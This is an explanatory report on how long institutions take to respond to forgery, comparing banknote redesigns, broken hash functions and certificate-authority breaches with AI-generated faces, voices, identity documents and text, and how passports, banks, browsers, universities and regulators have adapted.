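The Bank then paid for research at CSIRO, the national science agency, which led to polymer (plastic) notes. These can have a transparent window, which nobody can reproduce by printing on paper. The first, a commemorative $10, came out in 1988, and the last denomination changed over in 1996.

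Australia therefore took about 21 years to go from the forgeries to its first polymer note, and nearly 30 to replace the whole set. The United States took 17 years from its first studies to the last note of its 1996 family. The 1966 forgeries didn't make Australia faster, but they may have made its officials more willing to abandon paper, whereas the US Treasury was trying to preserve a familiar note.

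Australia's result also looks better than America's. Australia had about 10 counterfeits per million notes in 2019. Such rates usually count a year's detections, so the closest American equivalent is the roughly $90 in counterfeits passed over a year for every $1 million in domestic circulation, assuming that half of all dollars are abroad. Judson's figure of one in 80,000, or 12.5 per million, is less comparable because it measures the stock at one moment. Even the annual rates are only roughly comparable, because the Australian rate counts notes and the American rate counts dollars. Australia's currency is also far less widely used, so fewer foreign forgers have reason to copy it.

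### Why early warning didn't bring speed

Officials recognised the threat to the dollar in 1983, six years before copier-made counterfeits began doubling. If 1989 is the date the technique became usable, the recognition lag was negative. The redesigned $100 still arrived seven years after 1989, and the redesigned $20 nine years after. Casual forgers preferred $20s, so redesigning the $100 first was an odd defence against them, though the $100 was the note that worried banks abroad.

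Some of that time is hard to avoid. The Inspector General found that a security feature can take six to ten years to develop, partly because the Bureau has to buy equipment to test it and then more equipment to print it. Over 10 million machines worldwide handle dollars, and their makers need samples to adjust the machines. *Trump administration puts plan for Harriet Tubman $20 bill on ice* (Ward and Lawder, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that changing an existing note "takes many years in advance".

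An institution can do much of the work on a redesign before it needs the new note, but in 2007 the Council found that the Bureau had no research programme of its own for new features and mostly integrated ones that others had developed. Redesigns were also poorly managed. The Inspector General found that senior Treasury officials had stopped attending the committee that coordinates them, and one member said its meetings had turned into status updates. In 2016, without a recommendation from the committee, the Treasury secretary promised to unveil new $5, $10 and $20 designs by 2020. A month later the Treasury told a court that the first note would take until 2026.

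The Treasury also had little financial reason to hurry, because shops and the public must hand over any counterfeits they find and bear the loss. Officials did not want to unsettle people who held dollars, either. When the new $10 came out in 2006, they stressed that older notes would keep their full value, according to the Bureau of Engraving and Printing's *Redesigned $10 Note Starts Circulating Today* (2006). Older notes therefore stay valid indefinitely, and a forger can still copy a design from before 1996.

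### Whether waiting was reasonable

The delay up to the early 1990s probably cost little money. Forgers made at most $11 million in fake notes on copiers from 1990 to 1992, and police seized some of those notes before anyone spent them.

Better notes are also expensive. The Treasury Department's budget document *Bureau of Engraving and Printing* reports that the Bureau delivered 4.776 billion notes in fiscal 2025 at about seven cents each. A feature that added one cent per note would cost $48 million a year, so it would have to prevent nearly half of the country's counterfeiting to pay for itself.

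That sum leaves out the damage to trust in the currency. In 1993 many Japanese banks were reluctant to accept $100 notes, and nearly 88% of the counterfeiting cases that Interpol was investigating involved dollars. Losses are also low partly because the Treasury eventually redesigned the notes, so they don't show that doing nothing would have been safe. Judson cites a model by the economist Yvan Lengwiler in which a currency ends up with either no counterfeiting or a lot of it. If the model is right, a few years of small losses are poor evidence that an issuer can safely wait.

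The $50 note, whose counterfeiting began rising steadily in 2015, is a current test of this. The Bureau started work on a replacement in 2017, and the Treasury moved it ahead of the $5 in the queue in 2018. Even if the schedule holds, the new $50 will arrive in 2028, thirteen years after the rise began. By comparison, ink-jet forgery went from a handful of notes to more than 200 cases in the nine months from October 1992 to June 1993.

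## Forged digital certificates, 2004 to 2026

Browsers went on accepting one kind of forgeable digital certificate for eight years or more after mathematicians broke the formula behind it. They did so even though certificates, which identify websites, are small files, and a browser maker can change how it checks them with a software update. Replacing a banknote, by comparison, takes new paper, new printing equipment and adjustments to millions of machines.

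### How a certificate works

When someone opens their bank's website, the browser has to check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor who has redirected the connection. The bank's server sends a certificate, a file containing the site's name and a long number called a public key. Only the bank holds the matching private key, so an impostor can copy the certificate but can't use it to pose as the bank.

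Anyone could make a file that pairs a bank's name with their own key, so a certificate authority checks who is requesting a certificate and then adds a digital signature. The signature is a number that the authority computes with its private key and anyone can check with its public key. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of authorities whose signatures they accept. An authority on the list can also sign a certificate that lets its holder issue certificates to others, and browsers will accept those too.

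The authority first puts the certificate file through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, and then signs only the hash. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash. But there are more possible files than hashes, so some files must share one, which cryptographers call a collision. A forger who can construct a harmless certificate and a false one with the same hash can ask an authority to sign the harmless one, then move the signature to the false one. The signature is valid there too, although the authority has never seen the false certificate.

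Finding a file that matches a particular 128-bit hash takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. A forger who can choose both files needs only about 2⁶⁴ attempts to find two with the same hash, for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday even though probably nobody in it shares yours. For a 160-bit hash, the forger needs about 2⁸⁰ attempts, roughly 65,000 times more. Cryptographers consider a hash function broken when somebody finds a much faster method than this.

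To use a collision, a forger has to prepare both files, so it doesn't help anyone copy a certificate that an honest website already has. The danger comes from authorities that keep signing new certificates with a weak hash function.

### MD5 and the Flame malware

In 2004, Xiaoyun Wang and Hongbo Yu presented a collision for MD5, a widely used 128-bit hash function. *MD5 considered harmful today* (Sotirov, Stevens et al., 2008) describes how this led to a forged certificate. In 2005, researchers produced two certificates with the same hash, but both had to carry the same name, which made them less useful to a criminal. In 2007, Marc Stevens found a way to give files with different beginnings the same hash, so the certificates could carry different names.

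Some authorities kept using MD5. In 2008 the team collected about 30,000 certificates from authorities that Firefox trusted and found that about 9,000 used MD5. Six authorities had issued MD5 certificates that year, but one brand, RapidSSL, accounted for 97% of those in the sample. The team set out to forge a certificate using 200 PlayStation 3 consoles and $657 worth of certificates, and succeeded on its fourth weekend of trying. RapidSSL signed a harmless website certificate, and the signature was also valid for a false certificate that made the team an authority itself. The team could then have impersonated any website, but it had dated the false certificate to August 2004 so that browsers would treat it as expired and nobody could misuse it.

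VeriSign stopped using MD5 for its RapidSSL brand four hours after the demonstration, according to IT World Canada's *Rogue SSL certificate exploit puts VeriSign on the spot*. The change evidently wasn't difficult, so the four years before it were mostly a delay in deciding to switch. VeriSign moved to SHA-1, which cryptographers had already found to be weaker than intended, and its customers had to move again a few years later.

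Browsers still had to stop accepting MD5 certificates. A browser can't tell when an authority signed a certificate, because a forger can put any date on it. One forgotten service that still signs with MD5 is enough for a new forgery. Microsoft advised authorities to stop using MD5 but decided the problem didn't require a Windows security update. Mozilla's *Dates for Phasing out MD5-based signatures and 1024-bit moduli* gave authorities until 30 June 2011, because many websites still had MD5 certificates. Mozilla missed that date and shipped the change in Firefox 16 in October 2012.

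By then the makers of Flame, a spying program discovered in May 2012, had used the weakness. Flame infected computers mostly in Iran and spread by posing as a Windows update. Stevens (2013) explains in *Counter-Cryptanalysis* that Microsoft had known about MD5's weaknesses and had worked since at least 2008 to move its new signatures to better hash functions, but had overlooked a service that issued software licences. Flame's makers got that service to sign an innocuous-looking certificate, then used the signature on a forged one.

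Stevens at first assumed that they had copied his published method, but CWI, the Dutch research institute where he works, reported that they had their own variant, which no researcher had seen. This makes the case harder to date. The 2008 demonstration is the earliest known forgery of this kind, but a group that doesn't publish its work may have been able to do the same thing earlier.

In August 2013, Microsoft released an update that made Windows reject MD5 certificates (Microsoft, 2013). It waited until 11 February 2014 to install the update automatically, so that companies had time to replace their old certificates. Programs signed before March 2009 still worked even if their certificates used MD5, according to Microsoft's *md5 signature hash deprecation and your infrastructure*.

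### SHA-1

In 2005 Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Yu described a way to find collisions in the 160-bit SHA-1 with much less work than trying files at random, though still more than anyone could carry out. The US standards agency, NIST, responded quickly. Its policy of March 2006, reprinted in NIST (2022), required federal agencies to use a stronger family of hash functions, SHA-2, for signatures after 2010. But NIST's *Research Results on SHA-1 Collisions* (2017) records that the agency only discouraged SHA-1 from 2011 and did not disallow it for signatures until the end of 2013.

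The web moved more slowly than that. In 2011 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules, recommended that authorities stop using SHA-1 as soon as possible but gave no date, and three years later many still hadn't stopped. Mozilla (2014) then joined Microsoft and Google in setting dates: authorities should issue no new SHA-1 certificates after 1 January 2016, and browsers would stop trusting the old ones a year later.

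Google also began to penalise websites before the deadline, as Chromium Blog's *Gradually Sunsetting SHA-1* (2014) sets out. Over three successive versions of Chrome, a site whose SHA-1 certificate was valid into 2017 went from a padlock with a yellow triangle, to no padlock, to a padlock with a red cross. Sites whose certificates expired during 2016 got later and milder warnings. Because a new certificate would remove the warning, site owners, who were the authorities' customers, now had a reason to ask for one.

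Measurements of how well this had worked by late 2016 vary widely. Mozilla's *Phasing Out SHA-1 on the Public Web* (2016) reports that SHA-1's share of the web, as Firefox measured it, fell from 3.5% in May to 0.8% in October. But InfoQ (2016) cites the security firm Venafi, which found SHA-1 on 35% of 11 million public websites. Both may be right, because Firefox's figures reflect the sites people visit, while Venafi counted every site equally. If so, most users were safe well before most of the stragglers had acted.

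*SHA-1 Certificates in Chrome* (Whalley, 2016) scheduled Chrome's final rejection of SHA-1 certificates for the end of January 2017. On 23 February, *Announcing the first SHA1 collision* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017) presented two different documents with the same SHA-1 hash. Producing them took 2⁶³ hash computations, about 130,000 times fewer than the 2⁸⁰ that SHA-1's length should have required. That was still equivalent to 6,500 years on one ordinary processor followed by 110 years on one graphics processor. Firefox's ban reached all its users on 24 February, when it affected less than 0.1% of web traffic, according to Mozilla's *The end of SHA-1 on the Public Web* (2017). Microsoft's browsers followed in May.

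| | MD5 | SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| First published attack | 2004 | 2005 (theory only) |
| Authorities largely stop using it | 2009 | January 2016 |
| Practical attack shown in public | December 2008 (false certificate) | February 2017 (two documents) |
| Browsers reject it | October 2012 to February 2014 | January to May 2017 |

When CWI (2017) announced the SHA-1 collision, it complained that industry had been too slow. That seems a little harsh for websites, since Chrome had dropped SHA-1 a few weeks earlier, whereas browsers had been four to five years late in dropping MD5. But Google made Chrome and also supplied the computing power for the attack, so it had some control over both dates, and the narrow margin was not pure luck. Also, after Flame, nobody could be sure that someone hadn't already produced a collision in secret.

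CWI's argument was stronger elsewhere. Chrome let companies keep using SHA-1 on their private networks until 2019, and NIST plans to remove it from the last US federal standards that include it by the end of 2030, twenty-five years after the first attack.

### Why the browser makers could insist

An authority that gave up SHA-1 early gained little. Some of its customers had visitors whose old phones or software couldn't read the newer certificates, and those customers could buy a SHA-1 certificate from a competitor. The safety gain was also small, because a browser accepts a certificate for any website from any authority on its list. A forger needs only one authority that still issues SHA-1 certificates, so a bank was still exposed even if its own authority had stopped.

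The browser makers decide which authorities are on the list. A certificate that Chrome or Firefox rejects is nearly worthless, so an authority can't ignore a rule that all the main browsers enforce. There were also fewer authorities to persuade than the list suggests. In *Intent to Deprecate*, a proposal to Google's Chrome developers, Sleevi (2014) found that about 17 authorities, belonging to about 12 organisations, had issued 92% of the certificates that would still be valid in 2016.

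A browser maker takes a risk too, because users who can't open a website may blame the browser and switch to another. When Chrome stopped accepting MD5, it cut off schools and businesses whose network equipment still relied on the algorithm. This risk is probably why Sleevi wanted to match Microsoft's timetable and why the three companies shared a date. In late 2015, when new research made SHA-1 look even weaker, all three considered moving the cut-off six months earlier, according to CIO's *Google joins Mozilla, Microsoft in pushing for early SHA-1 crypto cutoff*. They kept the 2017 date.

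### The DigiNotar break-in

In June 2011 an intruder entered the network of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority whose customers included the Dutch government, and used its systems to issue certificates for well-known websites. One, obtained on 10 July, covered Google's sites, including Gmail. Every browser accepted it because DigiNotar's own equipment had produced a genuine signature, so a better hash function would have made no difference.

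DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it could find, but it missed the Google certificate and told neither the public nor the browser makers. During August somebody used that certificate to intercept traffic between Google and people in Iran. The certificate came to light at the end of the month because an Iranian user asked on a Google help forum why Chrome was showing a warning. Google had built into Chrome a list of the keys its own sites used, so Chrome could recognise a false certificate for Google, though not for most other sites.

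Browser makers began removing DigiNotar from their lists within about a day. The Dutch government at first wanted to keep its own DigiNotar certificates working. It took over the company's operations in early September, and a court declared DigiNotar bankrupt later that month. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, found at least 531 false certificates and about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, that had been exposed to the false Google certificate.

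A browser's check of a signature is a feature check, although a very strong one. It shows that an authority's key signed the certificate, but it can't show that anyone at the authority meant to sign it or that the website's owner requested it.

### Certificate Transparency

Google engineers proposed a remedy within months. Under Certificate Transparency, an authority enters each certificate in public logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to publishing the entry, usually within a day. Browsers reject certificates that lack timestamps from several logs. A bank can watch the logs for certificates in its name, and if it finds one it didn't order, it can have it revoked and complain to the browser makers.

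Outsiders also need a way to detect whether a log's operator has deleted an entry. Each log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until a single hash is left. Deleting or changing an old entry would change this final hash, which outsiders keep copies of. Checking that a certificate is in the log takes one hash for each level of pairing, or only about 30 for a log of a billion certificates.

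Logging lets a domain's owner find out about a false certificate sooner, though it doesn't prevent one from being issued. The DigiNotar certificate for Google existed for seven weeks before Google learned of it, and a log would have shown it within about a day. But logging helps only owners who check the logs, and many small sites don't.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical rules for the internet, published the standard as RFC 6962 in June 2013. Chrome enforced it in stages, starting in 2015 with "extended validation" certificates, an expensive kind for which authorities check a company's legal identity. That September the logs showed that Symantec, one of the largest authorities and by then the owner of VeriSign's certificate business, had issued a certificate for google.com that Google hadn't requested. Google made Symantec log every certificate it issued from June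 2016, and after further failures it phased out Chrome's trust in Symantec's certificates during 2018.

Chrome extended the logging requirement to every authority for certificates issued after 30 April 2018. Apple did the same that October, and Firefox followed in February 2025. Chrome therefore took almost seven years to adapt after DigiNotar, and Firefox took more than thirteen. Firefox's users benefited earlier, however, because authorities were already logging nearly all their certificates to satisfy Chrome.

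Mandatory logging took seven years to introduce, far longer than the few days it took to expel DigiNotar. Removing one company from a list needed no new equipment and hurt only that company and its customers. Logging required people to design and run the logs, and hundreds of authorities to change how they issued certificates. Even then, unlogged certificates issued before the deadline could remain valid for up to about three years. The CA/Browser Forum has since shortened such delays by limiting how long certificates last. In April 2025 its members voted to reduce the maximum life of a website certificate from 398 days to 47 by March 2029.

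### The move to post-quantum cryptography

A signature also depends on a calculation that only the holder of the private key should be able to do. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a sufficiently large quantum computer could work out the private key from the public one in the systems that websites use, such as RSA. Nobody has announced a quantum computer anywhere near powerful enough to do this.

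NIST began a public competition for replacements in 2016 and chose the first four in July 2022. In August 2024 it published three standards, one for setting up encrypted connections and two for signatures. These "post-quantum" methods run on ordinary computers but use different mathematics from the methods they replace.

Replacing encryption was more urgent than replacing signatures. A spy can record encrypted traffic today and read it when a quantum computer becomes available, whereas a forged signature is useful only while people still accept signatures of that kind. Signatures are also harder to replace on the web because the quantum-resistant ones are larger. The smallest version of NIST's main signature standard produces signatures of 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common signature today, and a browser typically receives several each time it connects to a site.

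Official deadlines allow a slow rollout. A NIST draft from November 2024 would discourage the most common key sizes after 2030 and disallow RSA and related algorithms after 2035. British guidance from 2025 set deadlines of 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest. AiSeek's *Anthropic and OpenAI Move AI Safeguard Migration* (2026), a news summary, gives the start of 2031 as the goal of US and British cybersecurity authorities but doesn't specify which systems the goal covers.

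In December 2026 the US government told organisations to speed up their transition to post-quantum cryptography. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle also signed, backed the new guidance on 2 December. The reason became clearer on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

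The companies named no algorithm, so outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether website certificates are affected. They said the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took this as a strong sign that a general collapse of cryptography isn't imminent. But both moved up the switch of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems to finish sooner.

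That leaves them at most seven months, which is very fast compared with the replacement of MD5 or SHA-1. But the standards they are adopting had been available for more than two years, and a company can change its own systems without waiting for people to replace old phones. Public websites can't complete the same change until browsers, certificate authorities and server operators all support the new signatures. The recognition lag is unknown because the companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries.

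Anthropic and OpenAI are also withholding their methods to give defenders time. Sotirov and colleagues withheld crucial details in 2008 for the same reason. The two companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Flame's makers worked out their own attack on MD5, which supports her view. Secrecy may therefore give defenders less time than the companies hope, and nobody will know how much until the migration is finished or someone else's attack turns up.

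## AI-generated documents, faces and voices, 2017 to 2026

The chip in a modern passport stores the holder's portrait with a digital signature from the country that issued it. As with a website's certificate, the signature lets border equipment detect any later change to the portrait, but it can't show that the portrait was accurate when the government signed it. Some criminals therefore submit a misleading picture for the government to sign, much as the researchers who tricked RapidSSL in 2008 did with a certificate request.

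Reddit users began sharing deepfakes in 2017, and convincing generators of images, voices and text reached the public over the next six years. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) points out that many procedures in finance, journalism, elections and the courts rely on proofs that used to be hard to fake. Most of the institutions involved have only begun to replace those proofs, so this is one of several cases, including passports, that are still unfinished.

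### One portrait for two people

Face morphing blends photographs of two people into a portrait that resembles both. Software marks matching points on the two faces, such as the corners of the eyes. It then shifts each face until the points line up, and averages the colours.

A face-recognition system turns each portrait into a list of numbers and reports a match if two lists are close enough. It has to allow some difference, because people age and lighting varies. Suppose two faces are 1.0 apart on some scale and the system accepts anything below 0.6. Neither person could use the other's passport, but a portrait halfway between them would be 0.5 from each and match both.

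An accomplice with a clean record can apply for a passport with a picture that blends their face with a wanted person's. The clerk sees a fair likeness and the state issues a genuine passport, which the wanted person can use at an automatic gate. Matteo Ferrara, Annalisa Franco and Davide Maltoni of the University of Bologna demonstrated the attack on two commercial face-recognition systems in 2014. In 2018 a German activist group, the Peng! Collective, obtained a real passport with a picture that blended one member's face with that of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief. Slovenian police reported more than forty criminal cases of this kind from 2021.

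The obvious remedy is for an official to take the photograph. Germany's interior ministry proposed this in January 2020, but photographers protested that they would lose business. The law passed that December lets photographers keep taking passport pictures if they send them to the passport office over a secure connection. It took effect on 1 May 2025, with three more months for offices that lacked the equipment. Germany's adaptation lag was therefore about eleven years, including more than four years of rollout. Most adult passports in Germany last ten years, so one with a morphed portrait could stay valid until 2035.

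Sweden had been taking passport photographs at police stations since 2005, nine years before the Bologna demonstration, as part of its move to passports with chips. Britain and the United States still let applicants supply their own photographs, and both accept uploads. The EU's 2019 regulation on identity cards suggested that officials take the photograph but didn't require it. ISO/IEC 20059, an international standard published in 2025, sets out how to test whether a face-recognition system resists morphs. It helps buyers compare systems but doesn't oblige any country to change how it collects photographs.

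Countries that keep accepting applicants' photographs need software to detect morphs. NIST reported in 2025 that a detector using a single picture could catch up to 100% of morphs while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photographs, but only if its developers had trained it on morphs made with the same software. With unfamiliar software, the detection rate could fall well below 40%. Detectors that also used a new photograph of the traveller caught 72% to 90% of morphs. This second method is useful at a border, but a passport office that can take a new photograph could put that photograph in the passport instead.

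### A meeting full of fake colleagues

In 2019 the head of a British energy company sent €220,000 to an account in Hungary because he thought his German boss had told him to over the phone. The company's insurer blamed voice-cloning software, though nobody published a recording. *The Emerging Threats of Deepfake Attacks and Countermeasures* (Buo, 2020) described similar frauds against finance staff but noted that the fakes still required expertise and specialist equipment. Ordinary criminals therefore probably couldn't use the technique widely until a little later.

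The best-documented loss came in January 2024 at Arup, a British engineering firm. An employee in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the chief financial officer in London, and suspected a scam. A video call with what looked like the financial officer and several colleagues reassured the employee, but everyone else on the call was fake. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) to five bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

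Hong Kong police believed that the fraudsters had prepared the footage in advance from public recordings. If so, an unexpected question might have exposed them. The Cairo Review's *The Future of Democracy in the Age of Deepfakes* notes that software can swap faces during a live call, which makes that test less dependable now. Calling the financial officer on a known number would still work, however realistic the video was. Arup's employee could have made that source check at any point, but did something similar only days later, when it was too late.

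Companies can adopt a call-back rule in an afternoon, so technology is unlikely to explain their delay. Fraudsters who ask for secret, urgent transfers also try to make employees feel disloyal for checking. To give banks a stronger reason to intervene, Britain has required payment firms since October 2024 to reimburse individuals and very small businesses for most transfers that fraudsters trick them into making, up to £85,000. The sender's and receiver's firms split the cost. The rule covers voice-cloning scams without requiring proof that the voice was cloned, but it would not cover a company of Arup's size.

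### Identity papers for $15

Banks also have to check people they have never met, typically by asking a new customer to photograph an identity card and then take a selfie. Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra (2026), in *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, distinguish two ways to cheat this check. In a presentation attack, the criminal holds a forged card up to the camera. In an injection attack, the criminal bypasses the camera and feeds a manufactured image straight into the bank's system, without using a physical card.

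An underground website called OnlyFake sold images of fake passports and driving licences for about $15 each, and some got past the identity checks of major platforms. Its operator sold more than 10,000 images and later pleaded guilty. American authorities recognised the problem quickly, and both the FBI and FinCEN, the US Treasury's office for financial crime, issued alerts in 2024.

Detection hasn't improved as quickly. Das and colleagues tested publicly available AI models on fake identity cards of a kind the models hadn't seen, and even the strongest accepted more than a quarter of them under strict settings. If OnlyFake's products did as well, a criminal who bought four for $60 could expect one to pass. Banks' commercial systems may do better, since they can also examine the device, the video and the customer's history. NIST's guidelines on proving identity added controls against injected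 and AI-generated media in 2025, eight years after the previous full edition.

A bank could read the document's chip instead of judging the picture, since an image generator can't produce the chip's signature. But Das and colleagues say this is unsuitable for many remote checks because it needs a specialised reader. Even a successful reading would not expose a morphed portrait.

### What three loan reviewers missed

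A loan application may include dozens of bank statements, payslips and tax forms. AI agents can now rewrite a name or an account number in the original PDF without changing the bank's fonts or layout. *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested such edits on three people who had worked as underwriters or loan processors.

The team started with 47 genuine documents belonging to one person. AI agents replaced that person's identity with the identities of three invented applicants but left every amount, date and balance unchanged. This produced 134 forged files, which the team divided into one package per reviewer. The reviewers knew the work was for research but not that anyone had altered the files. They returned 132 judgements, of which 115 were "clear".

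Only 14 judgements (10.6%) identified an actual alteration. In all 14, the reviewer noticed inconsistent numbers, such as two different account numbers in one statement or a taxpayer number that changed between forms. Nobody spotted an edit from its appearance. In seven of the 14, the reviewer also complained of odd backgrounds or cropped transactions, but the genuine statements had these features too.

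| Files reviewed | Judgements | Identified an alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers disagreed within the file | 23 | 9 |
| Numbers disagreed only between files | 78 | 5 |
| No disagreement found | 31 | 0 |

Three reviewers are far too few to give a detection rate for the profession. Every file was forged, so the study couldn't measure how often the reviewers would wrongly flag a genuine document. The reviewers earned $25 or $30 each for a job advertised as taking one to three hours, which works out to between one and four minutes per file. A lender might take more care with its own money. One reviewer later reported a labelling mistake and changed 18 files from "suspicious" to "clear". The authors work for Scam.ai, which develops tools for detecting forged documents, so they have a commercial interest in human reviewers doing badly.

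Still, the team deliberately left the mismatched numbers in. A forger who replaced each number consistently would remove every clue the reviewers used, though the reviewers might then find others. The authors recommend comparing documents with one another and getting records from the issuer. American futures regulators adopted the second method for brokers' accounts within days of the Peregrine fraud in 2012. Since open-banking rules took effect in 2018, British lenders have been able to get an applicant's transactions directly from the bank, with permission. A lender with such a connection has little reason to rely on a PDF.

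### Watermarks and signed records

News organisations and social media companies often have no issuer to ask about a video, because it may come from a stranger. They have put more hope in AI watermarks and provenance records, which are embedded in or attached to the file. An AI watermark is a hidden pattern that shows a machine made the content. A provenance record is a signed note of where the file came from and how people edited it.

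*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) explains that a digital signature should break if anyone alters the file, but an AI watermark should survive alteration because people who want to pass off a fake will try to remove the watermark.

One scheme for watermarking text uses a secret key to split the possible next words into two halves at each step, and makes the model favour one half. Ordinary writing would use favoured words about half the time. If 140 words out of 200 are favoured, the probability of that happening by chance is roughly one in 100 million. If someone rewrites half of the passage and the count falls to 120, chance would produce such a result about once in 350 texts, which is too often for a university to accuse a student. Computer code is harder to watermark than a story because the model has fewer acceptable words to choose from.

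Forgers can also add an AI watermark to genuine material. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich worked out the patterns of leading text watermarks for under $50 by querying the models, and could then imitate or remove them more than 80% of the time. With an equivalent method for video, a politician caught on a real recording might watermark it to support a claim that it is fake. People can also avoid watermarks by running a model without one on their own computer.

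The main system for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include camera makers, news organisations and AI companies. Its signatures give much firmer assurance than a statistical pattern, but the record is attached to the file, and anyone can remove it or take a screenshot that lacks it. Susser and colleagues point out that a missing record would be a reason for suspicion only if nearly every genuine file had one.

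A valid signature can mislead too. In 2025 a photographer found that the multiple-exposure mode on one of Nikon's cameras could make it sign an image it hadn't taken. Nikon suspended the signing service and revoked the certificates in September, within weeks of launching it. More simply, a forger can photograph an image on a screen, and the camera will correctly record that it took the picture.

Susser and colleagues would rather use watermarks to measure how much AI material is circulating, as epidemiologists test sewage to track a disease without testing each person. A music service could estimate what share of its new tracks came from AI companies that use watermarks. This seems a better use of a weak signal, but it wouldn't help an editor decide whether to run a particular video.

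### Laws that require a mark

Governments have begun to require these marks anyway. China's rules require visible labels and hidden ones in the file's data, and online platforms must look for them. India's rules require large platforms to ask users whether an upload is synthetic and to check the answer. California's law applies to AI services with more than a million monthly users and covers images, video and audio but not text. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark text, images, video and audio in a machine-readable form.

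| Place | Rules adopted | Marking duty begins |
|---|---|---|
| China | March 2025 | 1 September 2025 |
| India | February 2026 | 20 February 2026 |
| California | September 2024 | 2 August 2026, moved from 1 January 2026 |
| European Union | June 2024 | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale |

The last date in the table is a postponed deadline. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of older systems four extra months to adapt "without disrupting the market". The European Commission had originally proposed six. A voluntary code on how to comply came out on 10 June 2026, less than two months before the duty began, and Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). Uuk (2026) reported in *The Watermarking Era* that by late August Anthropic had set out how it would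 mark text from its Claude models.

The first of these duties arrived eight years after 2017 and three years after good image generators became widely available in 2022. Both figures leave out part of the adaptation lag, because a legal deadline doesn't put a check into general use. India began enforcing its final rules ten days after publishing them, too soon for platforms to build reliable checks. The law firm Cobalt notes that the EU duty doesn't apply to material already in circulation before 2 August, so older unmarked images can remain in circulation indefinitely.

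California's later deadlines require large platforms to show users any provenance data they find, starting in 2027, and makers of new cameras and phones to offer to record it, starting in 2028. If people use these features, editors will have more ways to confirm that something is real. Marks on AI output, by contrast, mainly identify the work of companies that obey the law, and a fraudster can use other tools.

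### Universities and the return of the exam room

Universities quickly found out how hard it is to tell whether AI wrote a text that carries no mark of its origin. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and students could use it to produce a passable essay in seconds. In January 2023 OpenAI released a free detector that, by the company's own figures, caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. At those rates, if 200 of 1,000 essays were AI-written, the detector would have correctly flagged 52 essays and wrongly flagged 72. OpenAI withdrew it that July.

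Turnitin, whose software many universities already used to find plagiarism, added its own AI-writing detector in April 2023 and claimed that it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of documents. Vanderbilt University calculated that even with a 1% error rate, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers the university submitted in 2022. It switched the detector off in August 2023.

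Researchers at the University of Reading submitted AI-written answers to the university's unsupervised online psychology exams under the names of 33 invented students. The markers, who didn't know about the experiment, failed to flag 94% of the submissions and gave the AI-written answers higher marks on average than real students got.

Some universities had already turned to supervised exams. In January 2023, within about six weeks of ChatGPT's release, the group representing Australia's leading research universities said its members would make more use of supervised and pen-and-paper exams. American campus shops later sold many more "blue books", the booklets in which students write exam answers by hand. Sales rose by more than 30% in one school year at Texas A&M, and by 80% over two academic years at the University of California, Berkeley.

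Universities could move this fast because they already had exam halls, invigilators and exam rules. Many had not put their exams online until the pandemic. Supervision is also more durable than AI detectors because invigilators don't have to recognise AI writing, though phones and smart glasses remain a problem.

Many courses still set essays, because a three-hour exam can't test whether a student can research a subject for a month. In a British survey, the share of students who had used generative AI for assessed work rose from 53% in 2024 to 88% in 2025, although much of that use was for explanations or summaries rather than writing the answer. Since 2025 the University of Sydney has by default allowed AI in unsupervised work, where it couldn't police students' use, and forbidden it in supervised tests. The recognition and decision lags were only weeks at the quickest universities, but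 rollout across the sector was still going on four years later.

### The elections of 2024

Simon and Altay (2025) conclude in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that deepfakes did not have the large effects many people predicted for 2024, when dozens of countries held national elections, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* cites a count of 215 deepfake incidents across 50 countries, or about four per election. It also cites a review of 78 uses of AI in that year's campaigns, which found no intent to deceive in 39 of them.

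Gavin Wilde, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the search for better detectors has distracted people from what protects them. In *Pyrite or Panic?* (2025), he argues for strengthening "institutional, rather than digital, backstops". On this view, voters in 2024 didn't have to judge each recording by eye or ear, because reporters, election officials, courts and the candidates themselves could investigate it and say where it came from.

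In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The political consultant behind it, Steve Kramer, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. Biden's campaign and state officials disowned the call at once, and investigators traced it through telephone companies' records, so nobody needed to settle whether the voice sounded artificial. Within about three weeks, the federal regulator had ruled that existing law banned unsolicited robocalls with AI voices. It later fined Kramer $6 million.

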